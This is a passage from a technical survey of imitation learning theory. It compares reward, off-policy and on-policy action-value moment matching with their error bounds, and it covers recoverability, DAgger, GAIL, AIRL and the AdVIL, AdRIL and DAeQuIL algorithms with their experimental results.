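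The adversary also has to move gradually. With $\alpha = 1$ and an adversary that still jumps between $-1$ and $+1$, the learner's mean swings between $-0.58$ and $+0.58$. The mean settles if the adversary takes small gradient steps on $w$ instead. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) proves a related result for a wider class of games, in which changing the rewards in this way makes play converge to a slightly modified equilibrium.

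Another remedy changes the update instead of the rewards. Moskovitz and colleagues use "optimistic" steps, which follow twice the current gradient minus the previous one, and prove that the latest policy converges when both players take them. They also prove that in some games, play does not converge if one player takes optimistic steps and the other takes ordinary ones. Sampling can also prevent convergence. In the simulations in *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No Regret Learning* (2020), optimistic updates did not converge when the players reacted to randomly drawn actions instead of the probabilities they were drawn from.

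## Reward moments and action-value moments

The algorithms for fixed features compare the rewards that the expert and the learner collect along their own trajectories, so the learner must either run its policy or know the transition probabilities. Swamy and colleagues showed that a learner can also match moments of action values, either without running its policy or by running it and querying the expert. They classified imitation methods by the kind of moment they match and by whether they match it on the expert's or the learner's states, and derived a bound on the imitation gap for each class.

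The action value $Q^\pi_t(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from step $t$ to the end if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. In this section, a task lasts $T$ steps without discounting, and each reward lies between $-1$ and $1$. The tree example is too short to show any difference between the classes because, with only one decision, an action's value is its reward and every driver decides in the same state.

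### The performance difference lemma

The link between returns and action values is the performance difference lemma, which Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, trace to a 1960 book by Ronald Howard and a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford. Suppose the learner runs its policy, and at each step we ask how much better the expert's action would have been than the learner's, if the expert took over from the next step on. The expected sum of these differences is exactly the imitation gap:

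$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)=\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi}\sum_{t=1}^T\Big[\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_E(s_t)}\big[Q_t^{\pi_E}(s_t,a)\big]-Q_t^{\pi_E}(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The proof given by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, hands over control one step at a time. Let $\pi_{1:t}$ be the policy that follows the learner for the first $t$ steps and the expert after that. Then $\pi_{1:0}$ is the expert, $\pi_{1:T}$ is the learner, and

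$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^T\big[J(\pi_{1:t-1})-J(\pi_{1:t})\big].$$

Both policies in each bracket follow the learner before step $t$ and the expert after it. At step $t$, one takes the expert's action and the other takes the learner's. Their returns therefore differ by the difference in $Q_t^{\pi_E}$ between the two actions, averaged over the states the learner reaches at that step.

Swapping the roles of expert and learner gives a version that uses the expert's states and the learner's action values:

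$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)=\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi_E}\sum_{t=1}^T\Big[Q_t^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)-\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi(s_t)}\big[Q_t^{\pi}(s_t,a)\big]\Big].$$

Both versions are exact. The learner can't evaluate either one, because it doesn't know the reward and so doesn't know the action values.

### Three games

Each way of writing the gap gives a game in which the learner picks $\pi$ to minimize the payoff and an adversary picks $f$ from a class of functions to maximize it.

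Reward matching is the game from the earlier sections, divided by the number of steps:

$$U_1(\pi,f)=\frac1T\Big(\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi_E}\sum_t f(s_t,a_t)-\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi}\sum_t f(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

The learner needs demonstrations and a way to run its policy, in a simulator or in the real world.

Matching action values on the expert's states, which Swamy and colleagues call off-policy Q or "off-Q" matching, has the payoff

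$$U_2(\pi,f)=\frac1T\,\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi_E}\sum_t\Big[f(s_t,a_t)-\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi(s_t)}[f(s_t,a)]\Big].$$

Recorded demonstrations are enough here, because the learner only has to propose actions in states that the expert visited. But the class of functions is harder to choose, because it has to contain the action values of every policy the learner might try, and these depend on the environment's dynamics as well as the reward.

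On-policy Q or "on-Q" matching makes the comparison on the learner's own states:

$$U_3(\pi,f)=\frac1T\,\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi}\sum_t\Big[\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_E(s_t)}[f(s_t,a)]-f(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The class now only has to contain the expert's action values, but the learner must run its policy and be able to ask the expert what they would have done in each state it reached.

The bounds follow from the sizes of these functions. A reward is at most 1 in absolute value, while an action value can be as large as $T$. To compare the games, Swamy and colleagues divide rewards by 2 and action values by $2T$, so that two values of the same function differ by at most 1. If the learner then reduces the worst-case payoff to $\varepsilon$, undoing the scaling and multiplying by $T$ steps gives an imitation gap of at most $2\varepsilon T$ for reward matching and $2\varepsilon T^2$ for off-Q matching.

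For on-Q matching, suppose that no single action can change the expert's action values by more than $H$. The scaled payoff then cannot exceed $H/2T$. If the learner gets it down to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of that maximum, the gap is at most

$$2T^2\cdot\varepsilon\,\frac{H}{2T}=\varepsilon HT.$$

### Falling off the cliff

Swamy and colleagues use the CLIFF task to show that the linear and quadratic rates both occur. An agent walks along the edge of a cliff for $T$ steps. Action $a_1$ keeps it on the path, and action $a_2$ drops it into a state it can never leave. The agent loses 1 unit of reward for taking $a_2$ and 1 for every later step at the bottom, so it loses $T$ in total if it falls at the first step. The expert never falls. The learner copies the expert except at the first step, where it falls with probability $p$.

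In the reward game, the adversary can penalise every step the learner spends at the bottom. The average mismatch per step is $p$, so an error of $\varepsilon$ means a fall with probability $\varepsilon$. In the off-Q game, the adversary is limited to the expert's states, which are all on the path. The learner disagrees with the expert in one of these $T$ states, so the average mismatch is $p/T$, and an error of $\varepsilon$ allows a fall with probability $\varepsilon T$. The table gives the results for $\varepsilon = 0.001$.

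| Horizon $T$ | Reward matching: chance of falling | Reward matching: expected loss | Off-Q matching: chance of falling | Off-Q matching: expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 10% | 10 |
| 200 | 0.1% | 0.2 | 20% | 40 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 100% | 1,000 |

Doubling the horizon doubles the loss in the reward game and quadruples it in the off-Q game. With a horizon of 1,000 steps, the off-Q learner walks off the cliff at the start of every run, even though it agrees with the expert in 99.9% of the demonstrated states.

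A fall loses the same amount of reward under both methods, so they differ only in what behavior an error of 0.001 allows. When $T=100$, the learner that falls 0.1% of the time has a reward error of 0.001 and an off-Q error of 0.00001, and both bounds limit the gap to 0.2. A learner that has only recorded data must make its error $T$ times smaller to get the same guarantee, and whether it can depends on how the error arises.

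### Recoverability

The number $H$ in the on-Q bound measures how much one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. Formally, an expert and a class of action-value functions are $H$-recoverable if

$$\Big|f(s,a)-\mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi_E(s)}[f(s,a')]\Big|<H$$

for every state $s$, every action $a$ and every $f$ in the class.

CLIFF is as unrecoverable as a task can be, because once the agent is at the bottom, the expert can do no better than anyone else. $H$ is therefore of order $T$. Swamy and colleagues contrast it with LOOP, a small task where the aim is to spend time in state $s_1$. A wrong action can take the learner to a state $s_2$ that appears in no demonstration. The expert would go straight back to $s_1$, so a mistake loses one step and $H$ is 1.

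Suppose $T=100$ and the learner makes the wrong choice at the first step of each task 10% of the time. In LOOP, a cloned policy has no data about $s_2$ and may stay there until the end, for an expected loss of almost 10. An on-Q learner asks the expert what to do in $s_2$ and goes back, so it loses only 0.1. In CLIFF, the expert's advice at the bottom is useless, so the on-Q learner loses 10, like the off-Q learner. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the formula $\varepsilon HT$ gives 0.1 for LOOP and 10 for CLIFF. On-Q matching therefore behaves like reward matching when mistakes can be corrected quickly and like off-Q matching when they are permanent.

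Ross and colleagues had proved the same kind of bound in the paper that introduced DAgger. Their bound holds for any task cost between 0 and 1 per step and has a constant $u$ in place of $H$. They note that $u$ is at most 1 if the cost counts only disagreements with the expert, since the disagreements end when the expert takes over. Under that cost even CLIFF is recoverable, so $H$ depends on the rewards under consideration as well as on the environment. Swamy and colleagues include this dependence in their definition, whereas earlier work treated recoverability as a property of the expert alone.

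It is unclear how many real tasks have a small $H$. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) acknowledges that recovery within one step, which its corrections for compounding error rely on, is often a very strong requirement. A car can more or less recover that quickly after drifting towards the edge of its lane, but not after a crash.

### When a small moment error is hard to reach

The linear bound for reward matching contains no $H$, which makes it look as if reward matching copes with permanent mistakes. Swamy and colleagues show with another task, UNICYCLE, why this is too optimistic. The agent should stay in $s_1$ forever. At each step there, a wrong action sends it to $s_2$, where it pays 1 per step and has only one action available. If the learner takes the wrong action in $s_1$ with probability $\kappa$ each time, the imitation gap is

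$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\kappa(1-\kappa)^{t-1}(T-t),$$

or roughly $\kappa T^2/2$ when $\kappa T$ is small. With $\kappa=0.001$ the gap is 4.8 for $T=100$ and 18.6 for $T=200$. Querying the expert does not help. The learner already has the right label for $s_1$, and in $s_2$ there is nothing to correct.

The linear bound still holds, because the moment error in this task is much larger than the classification error. At $T=100$ the learner spends 4.8% of its time in $s_2$, so its reward error is 0.048, while its classification error is only 0.001. To bring the reward error down to 0.001, it could take only about one wrong action in 50,000 steps, and at $T=200$ about one in 100,000. Unlike a comparison of actions, reward matching does measure the harm from wrong actions. But if a learner can't reduce its classification error below some positive level, for example because its network is too small or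 its sensors are noisy, its loss in such a task will be of order $T^2$ under any of the three methods.

### Where known methods belong

Behavioural cloning fits the off-Q game once we let the adversary use any function of state and action with values between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. The worst payoff is then half the total variation distance between the expert's and the learner's action probabilities, averaged over the demonstrated steps:

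$$\max_f U_2(\pi,f)=\frac{1}{2T}\,\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi_E}\sum_t\sum_a\big|\pi_E(a\mid s_t)-\pi(a\mid s_t)\big|.$$

If both policies are deterministic, this is the learner's classification error, the share of demonstrated steps at which it picks a different action. The off-Q bound then becomes the quadratic bound for cloning that Ross and Bagnell derived directly in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010).

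ValueDICE compares whole occupancy measures, which would normally require the learner's own trajectories. It avoids needing them by writing the test function as $f(s_t,a_t)=v(s_t,a_t)-\mathbb E_\pi[v(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})]$. When $f$ is summed along the learner's trajectory, everything cancels except the value of $v$ at the start, and the demonstrations supply the starting states. But $v$ is an action-value function, which can be as large as $T$ even if $f$ never exceeds 1, so the method belongs with the off-Q group.

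DAgger is an on-Q method because it trains on the expert's actions in states the learner reached. Maximum-entropy IRL is a reward-matching method because its gradient is the difference between the expert's and the learner's reward moments. Maximum-margin planning and generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) also compare rewards along trajectories. Maximum-margin planning looks for a reward under which the demonstrations score higher than every alternative by a margin. GAIL trains a neural network to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's, and rewards the learner for behaviour the network classifies as the expert's.

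| Moments | What the learner needs | Imitation gap | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | demonstrations and runs of its own policy | $O(\varepsilon T)$ | Abbeel and Ng's algorithms, maximum-margin planning, maximum-entropy IRL, GAIL |
| Off-Q | demonstrations only | $O(\varepsilon T^2)$ | behavioural cloning, ValueDICE |
| On-Q | runs of its own policy and an expert to query | $O(\varepsilon HT)$ | DAgger |

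Swamy and colleagues also designed a new algorithm for each group: AdRIL for reward moments, AdVIL for off-Q and DAeQuIL for on-Q.

Many of the methods in the table use a fixed loss or a divergence instead of an adversary with a class of functions. Swamy (2021) argues in *A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning* that the bounds also cover these methods, because a fixed loss is a class with one member. This argument is convincing for the lower bounds, since restricting the adversary cannot help the learner. The upper bounds hold only if a small value of the fixed loss forces every moment in the full class to be close. Classification error meets this condition, as the formula for cloning shows, but a loss that depends on only one feature would not.

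Some demonstrations, such as videos, record states but no actions, so they cannot be used with Q games or with rewards that depend on the action. Swamy and colleagues describe a hybrid for this case that compares value functions of the state along the expert's and learner's trajectories. Although the learner has to run its policy, the bound is still quadratic in $T$, at $4\varepsilon T^2$.

### Whether cloning errors really grow quadratically

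Swamy concluded from these bounds that access to a simulator or a queryable expert is necessary for learning good policies. The later work of Foster and colleagues, who found conditions under which cloning has only linear error, shows that this is too strong. Their argument replaces the average error per step with the probability $\rho$ that the two policies disagree at least once in a whole trajectory. The probability that they agree throughout is

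$$1-\rho=\sum_\tau P_0(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_E(a_t\mid s_t)\,\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

This formula is symmetric in the expert and the learner, so $\rho$ is the same whether we measure it on the expert's trajectories or the learner's. This removes the usual difficulty with cloning, which trains on one set of states and runs on another. If total rewards span a range $R$, the imitation gap is at most $R\rho$. In CLIFF with $T=100$, the off-Q learner has $\rho=0.1$ and $R=100$, so the bound is 10, which equals its actual loss.

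The horizon then matters only through $R$, unless $\rho$ also grows with the horizon. For a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues show that cloning with the logarithmic loss makes $\rho$ shrink in proportion to $\log|\Pi|/n$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. With 1,000 candidates, including the expert's policy, and 1,000 demonstrations, their bound on the gap is about 10% of $R$ at any horizon, with 99% confidence. In CLIFF, a learner sees the first step once in every demonstration, so its chance of getting that step wrong should not rise as the path gets longer. The loss in the table grows quadratically because the average error is held at 0.001 while the horizon grows.

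Holding the average error fixed is realistic if the policy must learn each step separately. Then $\log|\Pi|$ and $\rho$ both grow with $T$, and the quadratic rate returns. In Foster and colleagues' analysis, querying the expert also helps in this case, because their bound for a version of DAgger replaces $R$ with a recoverability constant that can be much smaller. They prove that if all the steps share one rule, no method can improve on the linear rate for every class of policies, even if it can query the expert and each mistake reduces the total reward by at most 1.

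These results assume that the learner can represent the expert's policy. When it can't, more demonstrations may not help. Ross and colleagues found this with a racing game in which a human steered a kart round a track floating in space. The learner was a linear controller that worked from a small image of the screen. Training on more of the human's laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries from mistakes. After 15 iterations of DAgger, each adding about one lap of data, the controller never fell off. The game put a fallen kart back in the middle of the track, so the task was recoverable by design.

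In their second test, Super Mario Bros., the cloned controller often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so the training data had no examples of being right next to an obstacle. In Swamy and colleagues' simulated robot tasks, by contrast, cloning from 25 demonstrations nearly matched the expert. It scored 2,083 against the expert's 2,154 on one robot and 2,526 against 2,585 on another.

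### Matching values without matching actions

DAgger queries the expert on the states the learner visits, but it still trains the learner to copy every action, even when the choice doesn't affect the return. On-Q matching is less strict. If two actions are equally good, the expert's action-value function under the true reward gives them the same value, so the learner can take either.

Viano and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called OVI with a guarantee on the number of expert queries. It learns the policy one time step at a time, starting with the first. To train step $t$, the learner runs its policies for the earlier steps and asks the expert for an action in each state it reaches. The adversary and the learner then alternate updates. The adversary picks the candidate value function under which the expert's actions beat the current policy by the most, and the learner reweights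 each action's probability in proportion to the exponential of its value under that function. This order keeps the data valid because the states at step $t$ depend only on policies that are already fixed.

The only assumption is that the candidate class contains the expert's action-value function. The number of queries depends on the size of that class, not on the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy. The bound on queries is loose, though. For a fixed range of returns, it grows as $T^5/\varepsilon^4$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the allowed imitation gap. For convex classes, the dependence on the gap improves to $1/\varepsilon^2$.

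Viano and colleagues tested a simplified version on four standard control tasks. The expert was a network with two layers of 64 units, and the learners had between 2 and 64 units per layer. With 64 units per layer, cloning and DAgger both did well. Both got worse as the networks shrank, while OVI still did well with 2. In a separate artificial task, OVI's return approached the expert's much faster than DAgger's did, although its trajectories never resembled the expert's.

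They also prove that both the queries and the value functions are necessary in the worst case. In one family of two-step tasks, a learner with recorded demonstrations and just two candidate value functions, one of them correct, still needs a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of states. This does not rule out off-Q matching, which assumes a class that contains the learner's action values as well as the expert's.

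In another family of two-step problems, the learner knows the reward exactly and may query the expert, but it still needs a number of episodes proportional to the number of states. It knows which states are good but not which actions lead to them, so it has to find that out state by state. The $O(\varepsilon T)$ bound for reward matching limits the loss once the moment error is small, but it does not limit the search needed to make the error small, which can be exponential in the horizon.

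## Learned discriminators and the comparison with adversarial methods

When the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, the learner can compute the witness exactly from the feature mismatches. A neural network can represent far more rewards, but no formula gives the one on which the expert most outperforms the learner. The learner therefore trains such a network, called the discriminator, to approximate the witness while it trains the policy.

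### A game between two networks

Training alternates between the two networks. The learner runs its policy for a while, then adjusts the discriminator so that it scores the expert's state-action pairs higher and the learner's lower. It then treats the scores as rewards and improves the policy by reinforcement learning. If $f$ is the only witness against the current policy $\pi_\theta$, a small change in $\theta$ changes the worst-case gap as if $f$ were fixed:

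$$\nabla_\theta\max_{f\in\mathcal F}\big[J_f(\pi_E)-J_f(\pi_\theta)\big] = -\nabla_\theta J_f(\pi_\theta).$$

Any policy-gradient method can therefore reduce the gap. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* used this formula with linear reward classes, for which the witness $f$ can be computed exactly. A half-trained discriminator only approximates $f$, so the policy may follow a poor gradient.

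### Deriving GAIL from entropy-regularised IRL

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, start from maximum-causal-entropy IRL with no restriction on the reward except a convex penalty $\psi(r)$. They consider the policy that results from first inferring a reward and then solving the MDP for it with an entropy bonus. They prove that the same policy solves a single problem:

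$$\min_\pi\;\max_r\Big\{\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)-\rho_\pi(s,a)\big)\,r(s,a)-\psi(r)\Big\}-H(\pi).$$

The proof, which uses costs (negative rewards), treats the occupancy measure as the unknown. The objective is then strictly convex in the occupancy measure and concave in the reward, so it has a saddle point. IRL finds the reward at the saddle point, and reinforcement learning finds the corresponding policy.

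The maximum in braces measures the distance between expert and learner, and the penalty determines which distance it is.

| Penalty $\psi(r)$ | What the learner minimises, besides the entropy term |
|---|---|
| zero for every reward | nothing: the occupancy measures must match exactly |
| zero inside $\mathcal F$, infinite outside | the worst-case gap over $\mathcal F$ |
| $\mathbb E_{\pi_E}[r-\log(1-e^{-r})]$ if $r$ is always positive, infinite otherwise | Jensen–Shannon divergence |

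With no penalty, a learner that has only a few demonstrations would have to avoid every state-action pair missing from them. The second penalty gives classical apprenticeship learning with an entropy bonus. This is Abbeel and Ng's objective if $\mathcal F$ contains the linear rewards with weights in the 2-norm ball, and Syed and Schapire's if the weights are non-negative and sum to 1.

The third penalty gives GAIL. Its first term cancels the expert's expected reward, which leaves

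$$\max_{r>0}\;\mathbb E_{\pi_E}\big[\log(1-e^{-r})\big]-\mathbb E_\pi[r].$$

Now write $D = 1-e^{-r}$, a number between 0 and 1. The expression becomes

$$\max_D\;\mathbb E_{\pi_E}[\log D]+\mathbb E_\pi[\log(1-D)],$$

which is the objective of a classifier that estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon label the classes the other way round.) The reward for the learner is $r=-\log(1-D)$. No partition function appears, and the penalty replaces the limit on the size of the reward.

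Let $p$ and $q$ be the expert's and learner's occupancy measures, scaled to sum to 1. The best classifier is $D = p/(p+q)$, and it turns the objective into $D_{\mathrm{JS}}-\log4$, where

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\big\|\,\tfrac{p+q}2\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\big\|\,\tfrac{p+q}2\big)$$

is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to $\log 4\approx1.39$ for distributions that never overlap. For the driver who goes straight 70% of the time and never goes right, it is 0.51, whereas the KL divergence of the expert from that driver was infinite. For the driver who takes each route a third of the time, it is 0.11.

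Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by $2\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{JS}}}$, so the imitation gap is at most $2\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{JS}}}/(1-\gamma)$ for any reward between $-1$ and $1$. In a one-step problem, a divergence of 0.01 allows a gap of 0.2, while an IPM of 0.01 allows a gap of only 0.01 if its class contains the expert's reward. The Jensen–Shannon guarantee covers every bounded reward, but only if the classifier is optimal. A real network may fail to detect some differences, in which case the true divergence is larger than the estimate from the training loss.

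### How GAIL performed

Ho and Ermon updated the policy with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how much the policy can change in one update. They tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks against behavioural cloning and two methods with linear rewards, one using Abbeel and Ng's reward class and the other Syed and Schapire's. The experts were policies trained on the true reward, and each demonstration had about 50 state-action pairs.

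On the three classic tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, GAIL always did best. On a reaching task, behavioral cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. On the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size, while cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. The linear methods did worse than random actions on Ant, a four-legged robot.

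GAIL differed from the linear methods in both its richer reward class and its divergence, so these results do not show which difference helped. Entropy contributed little, since Ho and Ermon set its weight to zero on every task but reaching. GAIL also needed about as much interaction with the simulator as it took to train the experts on the true reward.

### AIRL and the missing constant

When GAIL's learner matches the expert, $D$ is one half everywhere. All three of the driver's routes then receive the same reward, $\log2\approx0.69$, so the reward contains no information about what the driver wants. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) avoids this by building the maximum-entropy model into the classifier.

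The idea comes from *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, which classifies whole trajectories with

$$D(\tau)=\frac{\tfrac1Z\exp R_\theta(\tau)}{\tfrac1Z\exp R_\theta(\tau)+q(\tau)}.$$

Here $R_\theta$ is the learned return and $q(\tau)$ is the probability of the trajectory under the learner's policy, which the learner knows. This classifier is a sigmoid applied to $R_\theta(\tau)-\log Z-\log q(\tau)$, so $\log Z$ is just a bias term to fit along with the other parameters. The $Z$ with the lowest classification loss satisfies

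$$Z=\mathbb E_\mu\left[\frac{\exp R_\theta(\tau)}{\tfrac1{2Z}\exp R_\theta(\tau)+\tfrac12q(\tau)}\right],$$

where $\mu$ draws half its trajectories from the expert and half from the learner. This is the importance-sampling estimate from guided cost learning in another form. The term in brackets cannot exceed $2Z$, so no single trajectory can dominate the average, although the estimate can still be wrong if the sample misses important trajectories.

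Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, implemented this classifier and found that it overfitted and gave the policy a poor learning signal. AIRL therefore classifies single steps:

$$D(s,a)=\frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a)+\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

The policy's reward is $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$. The expected sum of this reward is the return under $f$ plus the policy's entropy, as in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Fu and colleagues show that the discriminator's gradient equals the maximum-likelihood gradient when the policy is optimal for the current $f$. In practice, the policy is only partly trained at each update, so the two gradients are only approximately equal.

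Once the learner matches the expert, $f(s,a)=\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$. For a maximum-entropy expert this equals $Q(s,a)-V(s)$, where $V(s)$ is the logarithm of that state's partition function. In the driver example, $f$ is $-0.51$ for left, $-2.30$ for straight and $-1.20$ for right. Maximum-entropy IRL gave these routes returns of 1.79, 0 and 1.10, with $\log Z=2.30$, and subtracting 2.30 from each return gives AIRL's values. AIRL learns these normalised log-probabilities directly, without summing over routes.

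AIRL's reward function also changes less than GAIL's as the learner improves. Setting AIRL's classifier equal to the best classifier gives

$$f(s,a)=\log\pi_E(a\mid s)+\log\frac{d_E(s)}{d_\pi(s)},$$

where $d_E(s)$ and $d_\pi(s)$ are the shares of time that the expert and the learner spend in state $s$. The driver has only one state, so the best $f$ is the same for every learner that sometimes takes each route. In longer tasks $f$ keeps changing until the learner visits each state as often as the expert does.

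*Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) points out that AIRL does not strictly follow the adversarial game. In that game, the reward for a policy update would hold the old policy's log-probabilities fixed. AIRL lets them change with the policy, which makes it an instance of a non-adversarial method.

Fu and colleagues compared the methods on four standard tasks with 50 demonstrations each, averaging over five runs.

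| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on whole trajectories | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1,358.7 | 140.2 | 1,642.8 |
| AIRL | −204.7 | 1,238.6 | 139.1 | 1,839.8 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1,537.9 | 141.1 | 1,811.2 |

GAIL and AIRL each outperformed the other on two tasks, so AIRL's more structured discriminator did not make it worse at imitation. AIRL had an advantage when Fu and colleagues changed the environment and retrained a policy on the learned reward.

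### The four approaches compared

The table describes each method in its basic form. IPM matching here means the reward-moment game.

| | Maximum-entropy IRL | GAIL | AIRL | IPM matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | likelihood of the demonstrations | Jensen–Shannon divergence between occupancy measures | the same likelihood, approached through classification | largest gap in return over a reward class |
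| Partition function | computed by dynamic programming or estimated from samples | absent | absorbed into $f$ | absent |
| Reward for the policy | current estimate of the expert's reward | $-\log(1-D)$ | $f-\log\pi$ | the witness |
| Access needed besides demonstrations | transition probabilities, or runs of a policy | runs of the learner's policy | runs of the learner's policy and its action probabilities | runs of the learner's policy |
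| Guarantee at the optimum | equal moments, so no gap for linear rewards | gap at most $2\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{JS}}}/(1-\gamma)$ for rewards between $-1$ and $1$ | the expert's policy, if the networks can represent the solution | gap no larger than the IPM objective, if the class contains the expert's reward |

GAIL and IPM matching both avoid computing the partition function $Z$, so this is no reason to prefer either one. They differ in which rewards they are robust to and how they constrain the discriminator.

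### Three algorithms built on IPMs

Swamy and colleagues designed AdVIL, AdRIL and DAeQuIL around the linear IPM objective. In theory, one player in each game, either the policy or the reward, should change slowly while the other responds nearly optimally. If the policy is the slow player, the learner can use a single past policy instead of a mixture, because at least one has a worst-case gap no larger than the average and the learner has already computed every gap. If the reward is the slow player, the policy's responses need an entropy bonus to keep them from jumping between extremes as the driver's did.

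AdVIL plays the off-Q game. Each round has two steps:

1. For a batch of demonstrated states, raise $f$ on the expert's actions and lower it on the actions that the policy proposes.
2. Change the policy so that it proposes actions with higher $f$.

AdVIL sets the discriminator's learning rate to 100 times the policy's, which keeps $f$ close to the best response to the current policy. Unlike behavioral cloning, which treats all wrong actions alike, AdVIL can give more weight to errors that are worse according to $f$. Its objective uses the same telescoping substitution as ValueDICE but doesn't include the expectation of an exponential.

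AdRIL matches reward moments, with rewards drawn from a kernel space. The witness then has a formula, so there is no discriminator network to train:

1. Run the policy and add its trajectories to a pool of all earlier ones.
2. Set the reward of a state-action pair to its average similarity to the demonstrations minus its average similarity to the pool.
3. Improve the policy on this reward with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, then repeat.

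Suppose two routes are similar under the driver's kernel only if they are identical, and the pool contains each route equally often. The rewards are then 0.27 for left, $-0.23$ for straight and $-0.03$ for right. All three reach zero when the pool has the expert's proportions. An earlier method, SQIL, always assigns a reward of 1 to the demonstrations and 0 to the learner's own data. Swamy and colleagues describe it as a version of AdRIL that never updates its discriminator, and therefore has no guarantee and needs early stopping.

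DAeQuIL extends DAgger, so it needs an expert to query:

1. Clone the expert to get a starting policy.
2. Run the policy and ask the expert for an action in each state it reached.
3. Find the function $f$ that most clearly separates the expert's actions from the policy's in those states, and store it with the states.
4. Retrain the policy against every stored function on its own set of states, with a small cloning loss added, and go back to step 2.

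Because DAeQuIL stores old states, the learner doesn't have to collect new trajectories after every gradient step, but it also doesn't solve the on-Q game exactly. The guarantee still holds if some available policy can match the expert's moments on the states that any other policy visits.

### The PyBullet and forest experiments

Swamy and colleagues tested AdVIL and AdRIL on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and Ant in the PyBullet physics simulator. They ran each algorithm five times and averaged ten episodes for each score. The offline methods, AdVIL, ValueDICE and behavioral cloning, trained on between 5 and 25 demonstrations. The others, AdRIL, GAIL and SQIL, trained on 5 demonstrations for HalfCheetah or 20 for Ant, plus 500,000 steps in the simulator.

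AdVIL matched ValueDICE and cloning on most tasks. It needed 50,000 training steps on HalfCheetah and 100,000 on Ant, compared with 500,000 for ValueDICE, but its policy could collapse with longer training. AdRIL beat GAIL on both robots and avoided SQIL's sudden drops in performance. It also learned a strong policy on HalfCheetah from far fewer demonstrations than cloning needed.

These results do not show that an IPM is better than the Jensen–Shannon divergence. AdRIL used soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method that reuses old data, while the GAIL implementation came from a standard library with few changes to its settings. AdRIL also needed careful tuning. Swamy and colleagues tried six intervals between reward updates, kept the one with the most stable training, and used a different sampling scheme for each robot.

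A simulated drone flying through a forest shows most clearly why the choice of moments matters. The expert sometimes passes a tree on the left and sometimes on the right. Like the cloned driver, a policy trained on squared error averages these manoeuvres, so it flies into the tree. DAgger asks the expert for more labels but still trains on squared error, so its drone crashes into the first tree it meets.

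For DAeQuIL, the researchers chose two moments, an indicator that a tree is directly ahead and the absolute change in heading. Whenever the indicator is on, the expert's change in heading is large, so the learner must swerve but can choose either side. Like $x^2$ in the driver example, the absolute change in heading treats left and right the same. Over ten trials, DAeQuIL flew much further into the forest than DAgger. Because the researchers supplied this feature, the test shows that good moments help, but not that DAeQuIL can discover them. On a lunar lander task where cloning already came close to the expert, DAgger and DAeQuIL did about equally well.

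### When the discriminator separates the data perfectly

Suppose again that the expert passes 1 metre to the left of the tree and the learner passes at 1.01 metres. An unrestricted classifier can separate the two perfectly, with $D=1$ at the expert's position and $D=0$ everywhere the learner goes. GAIL's reward is then zero both at 1.01 metres and at the tree, so it gives the policy no indication of which way to move. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is at its maximum of 1.39 in both cases.

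Total variation is an IPM with the same problem, so switching to an IPM isn't always enough. The Wasserstein distance avoids the problem by limiting how quickly its test functions can change, and limiting the slope of GAIL's classifier has a similar effect. If the input to the classifier's sigmoid can change by at most 10 per metre, the probabilities for the two positions can be no further apart than about 51% and 49%.

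In practice, researchers add a gradient penalty to the discriminator's loss, which discourages steep slopes at sampled points. Swamy and colleagues use one in AdVIL, which has no Jensen–Shannon term. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2024) uses one in its Jensen–Shannon baselines.

Another remedy is to train the discriminator less often. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that the frequencies of policy and discriminator updates need balancing even with a Wasserstein objective. It also finds that a good state representation is crucial for stability, because the Wasserstein distance depends on which states count as close.

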